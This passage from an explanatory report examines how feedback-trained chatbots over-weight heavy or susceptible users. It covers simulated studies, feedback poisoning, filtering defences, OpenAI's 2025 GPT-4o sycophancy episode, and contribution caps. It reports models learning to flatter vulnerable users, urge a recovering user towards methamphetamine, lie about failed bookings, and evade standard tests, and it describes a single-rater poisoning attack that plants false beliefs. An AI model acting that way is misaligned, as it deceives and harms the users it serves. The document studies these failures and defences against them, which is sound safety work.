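| Volume | Tomas sends 300 messages, and training counts each one | Yes |
| Susceptibility | A user gives a thumbs-up whenever the chatbot approves of a bad plan | No, although someone who talks more supplies more examples |
| Intent | A user votes for a false claim in order to spread it | Usually, because a few votes change little |

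Heavy use means high volume, but most of the simulations concern users' susceptibility or intent, so they are evidence about heavy users only where those users are also susceptible or hostile.

### Manipulating 2% of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on feedback from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and rarely gave harmful answers at the start.

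| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Struggles with a habit such as gambling and wants approval for it | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
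| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. The chatbot replied, and a separate language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by probability, so a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6 gave a score of 7.2. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, discarded the rest, and trained the chatbot with KTO. They repeated the cycle with new conversations from the updated chatbot until ratings stopped rising.

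When every user rewarded harmful behaviour, the model learned it within a few cycles. Problematic behaviour also rose sharply in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Many real people would rate a therapist higher for telling them a difficult truth, so the researchers then mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Susceptible users rewarded approval of their bad habits, and the others rewarded sound advice. The chatbot also received notes about each user, similar to a memory feature, which described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

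Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a version where 10% were susceptible, the researchers gave the model two copies of the same simulated user, a man who was three days clean and tempted to take methamphetamine again. The model urged him to take it when the notes about him listed dependence on the chatbot, and warned him against it when they listed openness to other ways of coping.

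The model learned to target susceptible users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In a population split evenly between susceptible users and others, favourite colour was the only clue, so the model learned to target people who liked red and spare people who liked blue. When the opening situations contained no clue, the model had to work out who was susceptible from the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

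### Why such a small share is enough

This result follows from what training maximises. Suppose susceptible users rate a candid answer 4 and a flattering one 9, while everyone else rates the candid answer 8 and the flattering one 3.

| The model's behaviour | Rating from the susceptible 2% | Rating from the other 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Flattering to everyone | 9 | 3 | 3.12 |
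| Flattering only to susceptible users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Flattering only the susceptible users raises the average by just 0.1, but it costs nothing elsewhere. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent this, because it is also an average over conversations. If the group makes up a share g of conversations, targeting it changes the objective by

g × (extra reward from the group − β × change in the answers the group receives).

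The value of g does not affect whether this is positive. A smaller group weakens the incentive and supplies fewer examples, but the best behaviour stays the same. In a blog post also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of examples probably matters more than their share of the training data. They point out that a model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris.

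The method of choosing examples may also have magnified the group's influence. If ten positive examples are chosen from the best rated of 160 conversations, about three of the 160 come from the susceptible 2%. If all three are chosen, they make up almost a third of the positive examples.

The group's share matters more when the model cannot be sure whom it is talking to. In the example above, flattery gains 5 points with a susceptible user and loses 5 with anyone else, so it pays only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. A clue is strong enough if it is more than

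(1 − g) / g

times as common among susceptible users as among others. When half of all users are susceptible, any clue will do. When 2% are, the clue must be more than 49 times as common among them. Explicit notes on someone's personality could easily be that informative, but a single question about train times would not be.

### When the model cannot tell users apart

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when users don't say what they want. They used RLVER, an existing method that trains chatbots in empathy by rewarding them for a simulated user's emotional reaction. In RLVER's standard pool, 24.6% of users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from 0 to 50% and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each mix.

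They then gave the models 1,000 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this figure at 34–36%, and each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points.

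Asking for honesty gave almost no protection. In models trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, the figure rose by about 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who did not ask.

The trained models could still tell who was at fault. Zhang and colleagues measured this ability as

discrimination = z(share of blameless posters endorsed) − z(share of at-fault posters endorsed),

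where z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. The original model endorsed 61% of blameless posters and 34% of at-fault ones, which gives 0.28 − (−0.41) = 0.69. Training on more validation-seekers did not lower this number. The model simply became readier to endorse everyone.

When the model could see users' goals during training, it tailored its answers to those goals instead. It endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than the original model with at-fault posters who had other goals. Feedback from a minority of users therefore changes everyone's answers a little unless the model can identify those users, in which case it mostly changes the answers they receive.

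The hidden case probably matters more for heavy users, because the effect depends on their share of training conversations rather than their share of the user base. Suppose 10% of users want validation and each have five times as many conversations as other users. They would supply 36% of the conversations. If the pattern from this experiment held, which nobody has tested directly, the model would endorse at-fault users about 8 to 11 percentage points more often than if each person counted equally.

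Some very heavy users seem vulnerable. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes people who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as after other messages. The study concerns people caught in delusional spirals, so it cannot show how common such spirals are among heavy users.

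### Replications with other models

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated the therapy, advice and politics experiments with 11 models of up to 14 billion weights. Half of the users were susceptible, and the paper measured how much more harmfully each model treated them than the rest.

Larger models showed a smaller gap in the therapy setting (a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but a larger gap in the advice and politics settings (0.81 and 0.72). Further tests traced the reversal to features such as whether the model had the role of a therapist and whether it had to infer the kind of user it was talking to. Larger models are presumably better at picking up such hints. Developers therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will be either safer or less safe.

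The training method may matter too. Williams and colleagues picked the best and worst conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful answer could enter the training data if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same message, which mostly strengthens behaviour the model already shows fairly often. They argue that earlier safety training can therefore suppress some harmful behaviour.

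Zhang and colleagues also tested publicly released models that other teams had trained for empathy. Five of the six usable ones were more likely than the models they were built from to endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty. Those models also differ in their data and training methods, so the user mix may not be the cause. Neither follow-up tested a susceptible group as small as 2%.

### What tests and filters missed

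Williams and colleagues ran their manipulative models through standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which included checking whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, and whether it completes sentences offensively. The scores often barely differed from the original model's, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users, and they matched for the model trained with 2% susceptible users. This makes sense because nothing in the tests marks a user as susceptible, so nothing prompts the model to behave badly.

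Zhang and colleagues likewise found almost no change in their Qwen models' scores on a standard sycophancy test. Their own test detected the problem because it separated people who were at fault from those who were not.

Adding safety data to the training mix helped little. In the therapy setting, harmful behaviour persisted even when most of the mix was safety data. The model's scores on the standard tests improved, however, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was solved.

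The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This reduced some harms, but the booking assistant switched from lying about bookings to discouraging customers from travelling, which the filter often missed. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot became harmful anyway. Among the answers that passed the filter, slightly more indulgent ones earned better ratings, and the chatbot seems to have extended that pattern to answers the filter would have blocked.

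When the researchers asked the model to write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, so reading that reasoning would not necessarily have helped.

### Are simulated users too easy to exploit?

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers built the weakness into the simulation. They told the simulated users to reward harmful answers, and the chatbot learned to give such answers. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who tried the harmful activity always enjoyed it. Simulators can also be exploitable in ways nobody intended. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that an agent trained with a highly predictable simulated user earned high rewards but became less robust, and recommends more varied simulators.

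Williams and colleagues accept that their simulations do not represent most people, but argue that the 2% result makes this less important because it requires only a few real users who reward harmful answers. Users might reward such answers because they want agreement, give a rating before the consequences appear, or cannot see what the chatbot did. The researchers add that running the experiment on real people would be expensive and could be unethical.

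This reply makes it plausible that susceptible users exist, but a model may not easily learn from them in a developer's data. The simulated users rated every response and followed their instructions fairly consistently. Real users rarely rate anything, and the same person may welcome flattery one day and resent it the next. Evidence from real products shows that models can exploit feedback. Han and colleagues' model, for example, learned to say goodbye to get hearts. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers commercial chatbots, concludes that reward models built on user signals are too easy to exploit for direct reinforcement learning. But neither example shows a model singling out a vulnerable minority.

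### False claims from a single rater

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one hostile user with no special access could change a model for everyone by writing prompts and voting on the answers. They mostly used a model with 7 billion weights and 2,000 training examples, of which the attacker supplied 200.

One attack promoted false claims about an invented animal. When the model later had to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, it chose the false one 51–65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check would have missed the damage.

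The number of hostile votes mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The researchers suggest that ordinary feedback does not cancel the attack because that feedback concerns other subjects. The attacker supplied about 1% of the votes but probably every vote on the false story. A sincere enthusiast could have a similar effect on an obscure subject, though the study did not test this.

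The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. It usually left out the false facts, which appeared in only 16% of answers even when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples. Insecure programming habits spread more easily and appeared in 60% of open-ended answers with the original 200 examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

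Training with DPO instead of KTO also weakened the attack. The paper calls the two results comparable, but the DPO figures it reports are only 11% for the forced choice and 5% for open-ended answers.

The experiments assume that a developer trains directly on users' votes without filtering out hundreds of similar votes from one person. The ordinary feedback came from a public dataset, not a product. Companies may have defences that outsiders cannot see, and a cap on votes per account would force an attacker to use many accounts. The false beliefs persisted outside the attacker's own conversations because training had changed the shared weights, but later training could still weaken those beliefs.

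### Guarantees against false feedback

Instead of testing one attack at a time, a developer can try to prove a limit on the damage any attack could do. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, do this for an attacker who watches the model change and adapts. One of their examples is a running average, which updates after each rating as follows:

new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × new rating,

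where η is the learning rate. If a share ε of the ratings is false, the estimate settles on average at

(1 − ε) × honest average + ε × attacker's average.

Suppose honest users rate a chatbot 7 out of 10 on average. An attacker who supplies 2% of the ratings and always gives a 1 can lower the long-run average only to 6.88, and changing the timing of those ratings would not lower it further.

Limits for trained models are harder to calculate. Bose and colleagues obtained them for simple linear classifiers, including a basic reward model that predicts how helpful an answer is. They considered attackers who control 1–5% of the data, and chose training settings that minimise

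ordinary error + κ × worst-case error under attack.

A larger κ increases protection but lowers everyday accuracy. The researchers leave deep neural networks, which include language models, to future work.

The guarantee depends on the attacker's share of the data, so it weakens if hostile users rate more often than honest ones.

### Telling helpers from trolls

A developer can also try to remove false feedback before training. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, compared judging each example separately with judging a user's whole record when training a classifier to recognise unsafe messages. They divided messages that paid workers had labelled among simulated users, with about ten messages each, and made half of those users trolls.

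To find suspicious labels, the researchers trained models on part of the data and compared the models' predictions with the labels in the rest. One method removed each label that disagreed with the prediction. Another removed all labels from any user whose labels disagreed too often. A third removed the worst users' labels first, then the remaining suspicious labels. The table shows the final classifier's error rate.

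| Training data | Trolls who reverse 80% of labels | Trolls who label 80% at random | Trolls who call everything safe | Trolls who submit only subtle unsafe messages and call them safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 31% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels removed | 19% | 8% | 20% | 31% |
| Suspicious users removed | 23% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| Both removed | 12% | 8% | 10% | 28% |
| All troll examples removed, using the known answers | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

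Knowing who gave each label helped most when combined with checks on single labels. Removing whole users did worse than removing single labels against the first two kinds of troll, partly because it also removed the labels those trolls had got right. None of the methods helped against the trolls in the last column, and most made the classifier worse. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of the same kind of message, so the models had nothing to compare the false labels with.

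The researchers also tried a softer method, which gives each label a score of

α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other labels.

When α is small, the method can keep an odd-looking label if the user who gave it has a good record. On 527 messages from people who talked to BlenderBot 3, this method found poor-quality messages more accurately than judging each message alone. That test covered people's messages, not their ratings of the chatbot.

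Methods that evaluate users by their past ratings work best on people who rate often, so they may wrongly exclude more of the people who rate rarely and give heavy users even more weight. Ju and colleagues did not study this effect. Suppose a developer removes anyone whose ratings disagree with the model's predictions more than half the time, and an honest user disagrees 10% of the time. An honest user who rates once would have a 10% chance of being removed, while one who rates ten times would have a chance of about 1 in 7,000.

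## What happened at ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026

ChatGPT is the best-documented case of user feedback changing a model used by hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI has explained some of what happened, and journalists have learned more from its staff. Neither source shows what part heavy users played, so any conclusion about their role is an inference.

### The update of April 25, 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

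The update combined several changes, including work on memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that look harmless on their own can add up. In a hypothetical example, suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and two new rewards each favour the flattering answer by 0.2. The candid answer still wins by 0.1 if only one new reward is added, but the flattering answer wins by 0.1 if both are.

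OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives the simpler explanation that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI shapes its models, so the extra reward probably strengthened the influence ratings already had.

OpenAI's automatic tests of the new version generally looked good, and A/B tests suggested that users liked it. None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers worried about the change in tone, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the new version, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

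After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. Using volunteers could add to heavy users' influence, since people who sign up to test a chatbot are probably more enthusiastic about it than most.

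### The version called HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) covered the same events in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, for which The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

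The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag the problem.

The reporting also emphasizes users' daily return more than OpenAI did. The post-mortem refers to it only by including "usage patterns" among the things that A/B tests compare. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, and by April 2025 the rate at which they returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

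Choosing a winner by daily return can push a model towards flattery even if no reward in training favours it. Suppose a developer compares five versions that differ at random and releases the one with the highest daily return. On average, the winner will be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on that measure. If flattery and daily return have a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected flattery is

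1.16 × ρ

standard deviations above the mean. With ρ = 0.3, that is about 0.35 for one update. After five updates, each starting from the last winner, it would be about 1.7, if the versions kept varying by the same amount. OpenAI has not published the correlation or said how much daily return counted in its decision.

OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to GG, an update from late March that was also sycophantic. It chose GG partly to keep that update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them.

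*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), describes a shift in GPT-4o's development towards one-click feedback from users instead of professional evaluations. One person who worked on the model said the approach had produced a "wow" increase in daily users. The blogger ziyunli quotes further passages from the report in a post of the same title. OpenAI staff called the method "local user preference optimization", and it used users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

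### Did heavy users cause the flattery?

OpenAI has not published who gave the thumbs ratings behind the extra reward. Light users may enjoy compliments as much as heavy users do. If so, weighting all users equally would have produced the same flattery.

Daily return gives a clearer reason to suspect that frequent visitors get extra weight. The expected number of visitors on a given day is the sum of every user's chance of visiting. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users each have a 60% chance and the other 950 each have a 10% chance. If an update raises the first group's chance to 90% and lowers the second group's to 9%, the expected number of daily visitors rises from 125 to 130.5, even though 950 users are less likely to visit.

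| People who visit at least once in | Before the update | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 125 | 130.5 | +4.4% |
| A week | 546 | 509 | −6.7% |
| 30 days | 960 | 944 | −1.6% |

A developer who looked only at daily visits would release this update, although 95% of users now come less often.

There is a limit to this effect, because daily return counts each person at most once a day. Tomas's 300 messages in one visit count no more than a single question. Someone who already visits every day, like Amina, cannot raise the figure at all. If an update adds a small amount δ to the logarithm of everyone's odds of visiting, a person's chance p changes by about

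p × (1 − p) × δ.

A person who visits on 50% of days then changes the total about 13 times as much as someone who visits on 2% of days, and about five times as much as someone who visits on 95% of days. The measure is most sensitive to regular visitors who could still come more often.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH and complained immediately. One of them asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Many of these vocal users were probably heavy users, since someone who reads dozens of answers a day is more likely to notice that ChatGPT praises every idea. So some heavy users may have helped end the flattery that others rewarded.

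Heavy users may also have received more sycophancy. OpenAI says that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad increase, and frequent users give ChatGPT more to remember. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. Some of the people affected by ChatGPT's agreeableness that spring and summer used it for many hours a day. These cases show that some heavy users were seriously harmed, but not whose feedback trained the model. In simulations, models have learned to flatter only the users who reward it, but nobody has published evidence of this in ChatGPT.

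### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Many people missed GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. That Sunday, Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back, and it did for paying users.

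OpenAI did this even though usage and growth looked good after the launch, as Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*. Turley said the company had removed the old models because most people found choosing between them confusing. It had kept them on its $200-a-month plan for power users, but had not realised how many power users were on cheaper plans. He argued that data may not show these people's feelings adequately, so a company also has to spend time where they talk. OpenAI had followed its measurements over its testers' doubts in April, but in August it responded to a group of users whose unhappiness its measurements did not show.

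The arrangement lasted about six months. In late September 2025, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and explained that "only 0.1% of users" were still choosing it each day. It also said that feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and support for creative work.

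If the 0.1% is a share of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, it is about 800,000 people. More may have used GPT-4o occasionally, because someone who chose it only on Saturdays would be counted on only one day in seven.

The 0.1% figure is also a share of all users, including those who could not choose GPT-4o. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes a petition that makes this objection. Free users could not select GPT-4o, and ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5 until they changed it back. If one user in twenty could select the model, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could.

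### Was a small group heard too much?

The argument that OpenAI listened too closely starts with the small number of people who were posting. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025, which came from only 381 accounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts over eight months, or almost ten posts per account. Anyone who judged the strength of feeling by the number of posts would be using interaction weighting.

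OpenAI used feedback from this small group of GPT-4o supporters to change later models, so the group may have affected users who had never heard of the protest. OpenAI has not explained how much of the change applied to default answers and how much applied only to optional settings, such as a "Friendly" style.

The attachment may also be a product of the training that caused the trouble in April. A model trained on approval can become very good at winning it, and users' loyalty is then poor evidence that the model serves them well. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. Turley said that when someone calls ChatGPT their only and best friend, it feels like a side effect, not something he wanted to build.

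The protesters' best reply is that what each person stands to lose matters more than how many people are affected. Removing a model can undo months of work for someone who built a business around it, but it is a small inconvenience to someone who barely noticed which model they had. About 13% of the posts in Lai's study described this kind of practical dependence, and about 27% described an emotional attachment. One user said losing GPT-4o without notice was a huge blow to a creative business. Lai concludes that taking away the choice of model helped turn private complaints into a protest about users' rights.

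Wu found a similar mixture among the 22,879 posts that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o. Each post could have up to two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and ethics | 25.2% |
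| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

These are shares of posts, so people who post more count for more. A language model assigned the categories. The mix also differs by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found expressions of attachment in 78.4% of Japanese posts soon after the first removal, compared with 38.2% of English ones.

GPT-4o's users had a strong claim to fair notice and time to move their work, because keeping the model as an option uses OpenAI's computing power but leaves other people's answers unchanged. The possible harm to vulnerable people is still a reason not to offer it indefinitely. These users had a much weaker claim to shape the default model, because that changes the answers everyone else gets. Turley's proposal in August roughly followed this division, with simplicity for "the 90 percent" and a setting for the "vocal minority of power users".

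OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of the final removal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer model cold. This time OpenAI did not change its decision. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, which it had adapted in response to users' feedback, from ChatGPT only 26 days after GPT-4o.

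The campaign has continued, and its main petition had 23,930 signatures by October 11, 2026, according to 量子位. That is about 3% of the 800,000 people who still chose GPT-4o, so most of them probably never signed. Some supporters now ask OpenAI to publish the model's weights or at least promise not to delete them. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that the model will also disappear from the API in January 2027.

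Users of a much newer model made a similar protest. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported in November that fans of GPT-5.6 considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. People can evidently resent losing a familiar model other than GPT-4o, so sycophancy is unlikely to explain all of users' earlier attachment to GPT-4o.

### Long-term satisfaction as a target

In its first statement about the April update, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when it collects and uses feedback. It has not publicly explained how it defines or measures long-term satisfaction.

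OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people did what they came to do. The company also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In a March 2026 podcast, summarised in Stellar Moments' *ChatGPT's Next Act* (2026), Turley had to divide 100 points among possible measures of success. He put all 100 on long-term retention, which he described as whether people come back in three months.

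Reports from inside the company suggest that shorter-term measures still mattered. In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley warned staff that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that in December, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He reportedly believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of that approach. This does not contradict OpenAI's statement about time spent, because a chatbot can gain daily users while each spends less time on it.

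Measuring whether users return after three months has advantages over counting thumbs-ups. Amina, Tomas and Ruth each count once, however much they write or rate, and people have time to tire of flattery they liked at first.

The main objection is that people also return to things they depend on. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people come back to one version of a chatbot after three months because it helps them. With another version, 560 come back for that reason and 80 because they feel unable to stop. The second version has higher retention, 64% against 60%, although it helps fewer people. Counting every user equally does not fix this, because retention does not show why people returned.

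Asking users whether they are satisfied may not show whether ChatGPT is good for them. In an August 2025 post quoted in Storyboard18's *AI dangers*, Altman described users who think they feel better after talking to ChatGPT while it nudges them away from their longer-term well-being. These users could sincerely say they are satisfied. OpenAI found in its study of emotional use that longer daily use correlated with worse outcomes.

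In the same post, Altman suggested another measure, pointing out that ChatGPT can ask people how they are doing with their short-term and long-term goals (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). Their answers would be better evidence than a return visit, because someone who wanted to make more friends could report that they had not made any. But people who have stopped using ChatGPT cannot answer, and heavy users would have more chances to respond.

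Another approach is to set some standards that do not depend on users' approval. In October 2026, the Hungarian report *Egy korszak véget ér*, from PCWPlus, described OpenAI's growing emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict people when they are wrong. Such a rule can apply even if the correction makes someone less likely to return.

Long-term measures are also slow. GPT-4o received a major update about every ten weeks in its first year. At that pace, OpenAI would replace most versions before learning whether their users came back after three months. To use long-term satisfaction when choosing a version, OpenAI would have to predict it from early signals such as ratings and return visits, which looked good for HH.

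## Corrections for over-weighted users, and how they were tested

A developer can reduce heavy users' influence by limiting how much each person contributes, changing the weight of each rating, training for the group the model serves worst, or recruiting other raters. It can also stop using feedback as a reward and use it only to find faults. Researchers have tested most of these corrections on research datasets or simulated raters, and only a few on people using a real product.

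### Limiting what each person contributes

With a contribution cap, the developer keeps up to a set number of examples from each person and discards the rest. Take again the chatbot whose 50 heavy users leave 100 ratings each and prefer style A 80% of the time, while its 950 light users leave two each and prefer A 30% of the time. If the developer chooses at random which ratings to keep, the expected results are:

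| Cap per person | Ratings kept | Heavy users' share of ratings | Support for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,900 | 72% | 66% |
| 50 | 4,400 | 57% | 58% |
| 20 | 2,900 | 34% | 47% |
| 5 | 2,150 | 12% | 36% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 5% | 32.5% |

A cap of 2 gives the same answer as user weighting, because everyone then supplies exactly two ratings. A cap of 200, which OpenAI used for the InstructGPT prompts, would change nothing here.

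The cap of 2 discards 71% of the ratings but removes an error of 34 percentage points. If the ratings are independent, the margin of error grows only from about 1.1 to 2.1 points.

A cap also requires the developer to keep user identifiers that it could otherwise delete to protect privacy, a conflict that *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes. Some examples, such as a coding session that two colleagues share, belong to several people. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points to algorithms that keep as many of these examples as possible without exceeding anyone's limit. A cap applies to accounts, so a person with five accounts gets five times the limit.

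### How low to set the cap

Much of the research on caps comes from differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell from a result whether a particular person's data went into it. In its basic form, adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, explain why heavy users make this expensive. The noise has to hide the largest contribution anyone could make, so a few very active people can force the developer to add a lot of it. Suppose a company wants to publish its total number of ratings and caps each person at T. The expected error is at most

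T/ε + number of ratings the cap discards,

where T/ε is the average size of the noise. A high cap adds noise and a low cap discards data. The bound is lowest when T equals the (1/ε)-th largest contribution. In the example with 6,900 ratings and ε = 0.1, that is the tenth largest, which is 100, so the company should discard nothing and accept an average error of 1,000. With ε = 0.01 it is the hundredth largest, which is 2, and the error could reach 5,100.

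The right cap therefore depends on the privacy level. Amin and colleagues confirmed this on 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people. Capping at the median contribution, a common rule of thumb, was far from optimal at many privacy levels, and so was capping at the 95th percentile.

They prove a similar trade-off for training a model. A lower cap reduces the privacy noise but adds bias, unless all users are alike. They also find that no cap eliminates both errors, even with unlimited data, because a very active user's share of the data does not shrink as the dataset grows. In their simulations, the best cap limited only two to eight users.

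A chatbot's developer may still have reason to limit more than its eight busiest users. Amin and colleagues measure bias against the original data, in which every interaction counts equally. By that standard, a cap of 5 in the chatbot example creates 30 points of bias, because it moves support for A from 66% to 36%. If the developer wants every person to count equally, the same cap removes 30 of the 34 points of heavy-user bias.

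In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how much caps reduce a language model's performance. They trained a small GPT-2 model on emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender wrote two of the emails, and the busiest wrote 5,049. The table gives the model's perplexity on other emails (lower is better).

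| Cap per sender | No privacy noise | ε = 8 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 emails | 23.0 | 30.1 | 32.0 | 35.7 |
| 5 emails | 19.9 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 34.3 |
| 10 emails | 19.5 | 28.5 | 31.5 | 35.2 |

Without noise, raising the cap from 2 to 5 helped far more than raising it from 5 to 10. Learning how people write evidently takes more data than estimating one preference. The results do not show whether occasional senders gained as much as frequent ones.

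The developer must also choose which examples to keep. With a cap of 10 emails per sender, keeping the longest ones worked slightly better than choosing at random. A chatbot developer who copied this rule would train mostly on people's longest conversations, which may not resemble their usual ones.

Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, compared two ways of training under a cap. One draws examples at random from the capped data. The other, which resembles user weighting, draws people at random, averages the changes that each person's examples would make to the model, and then combines those averages across people.

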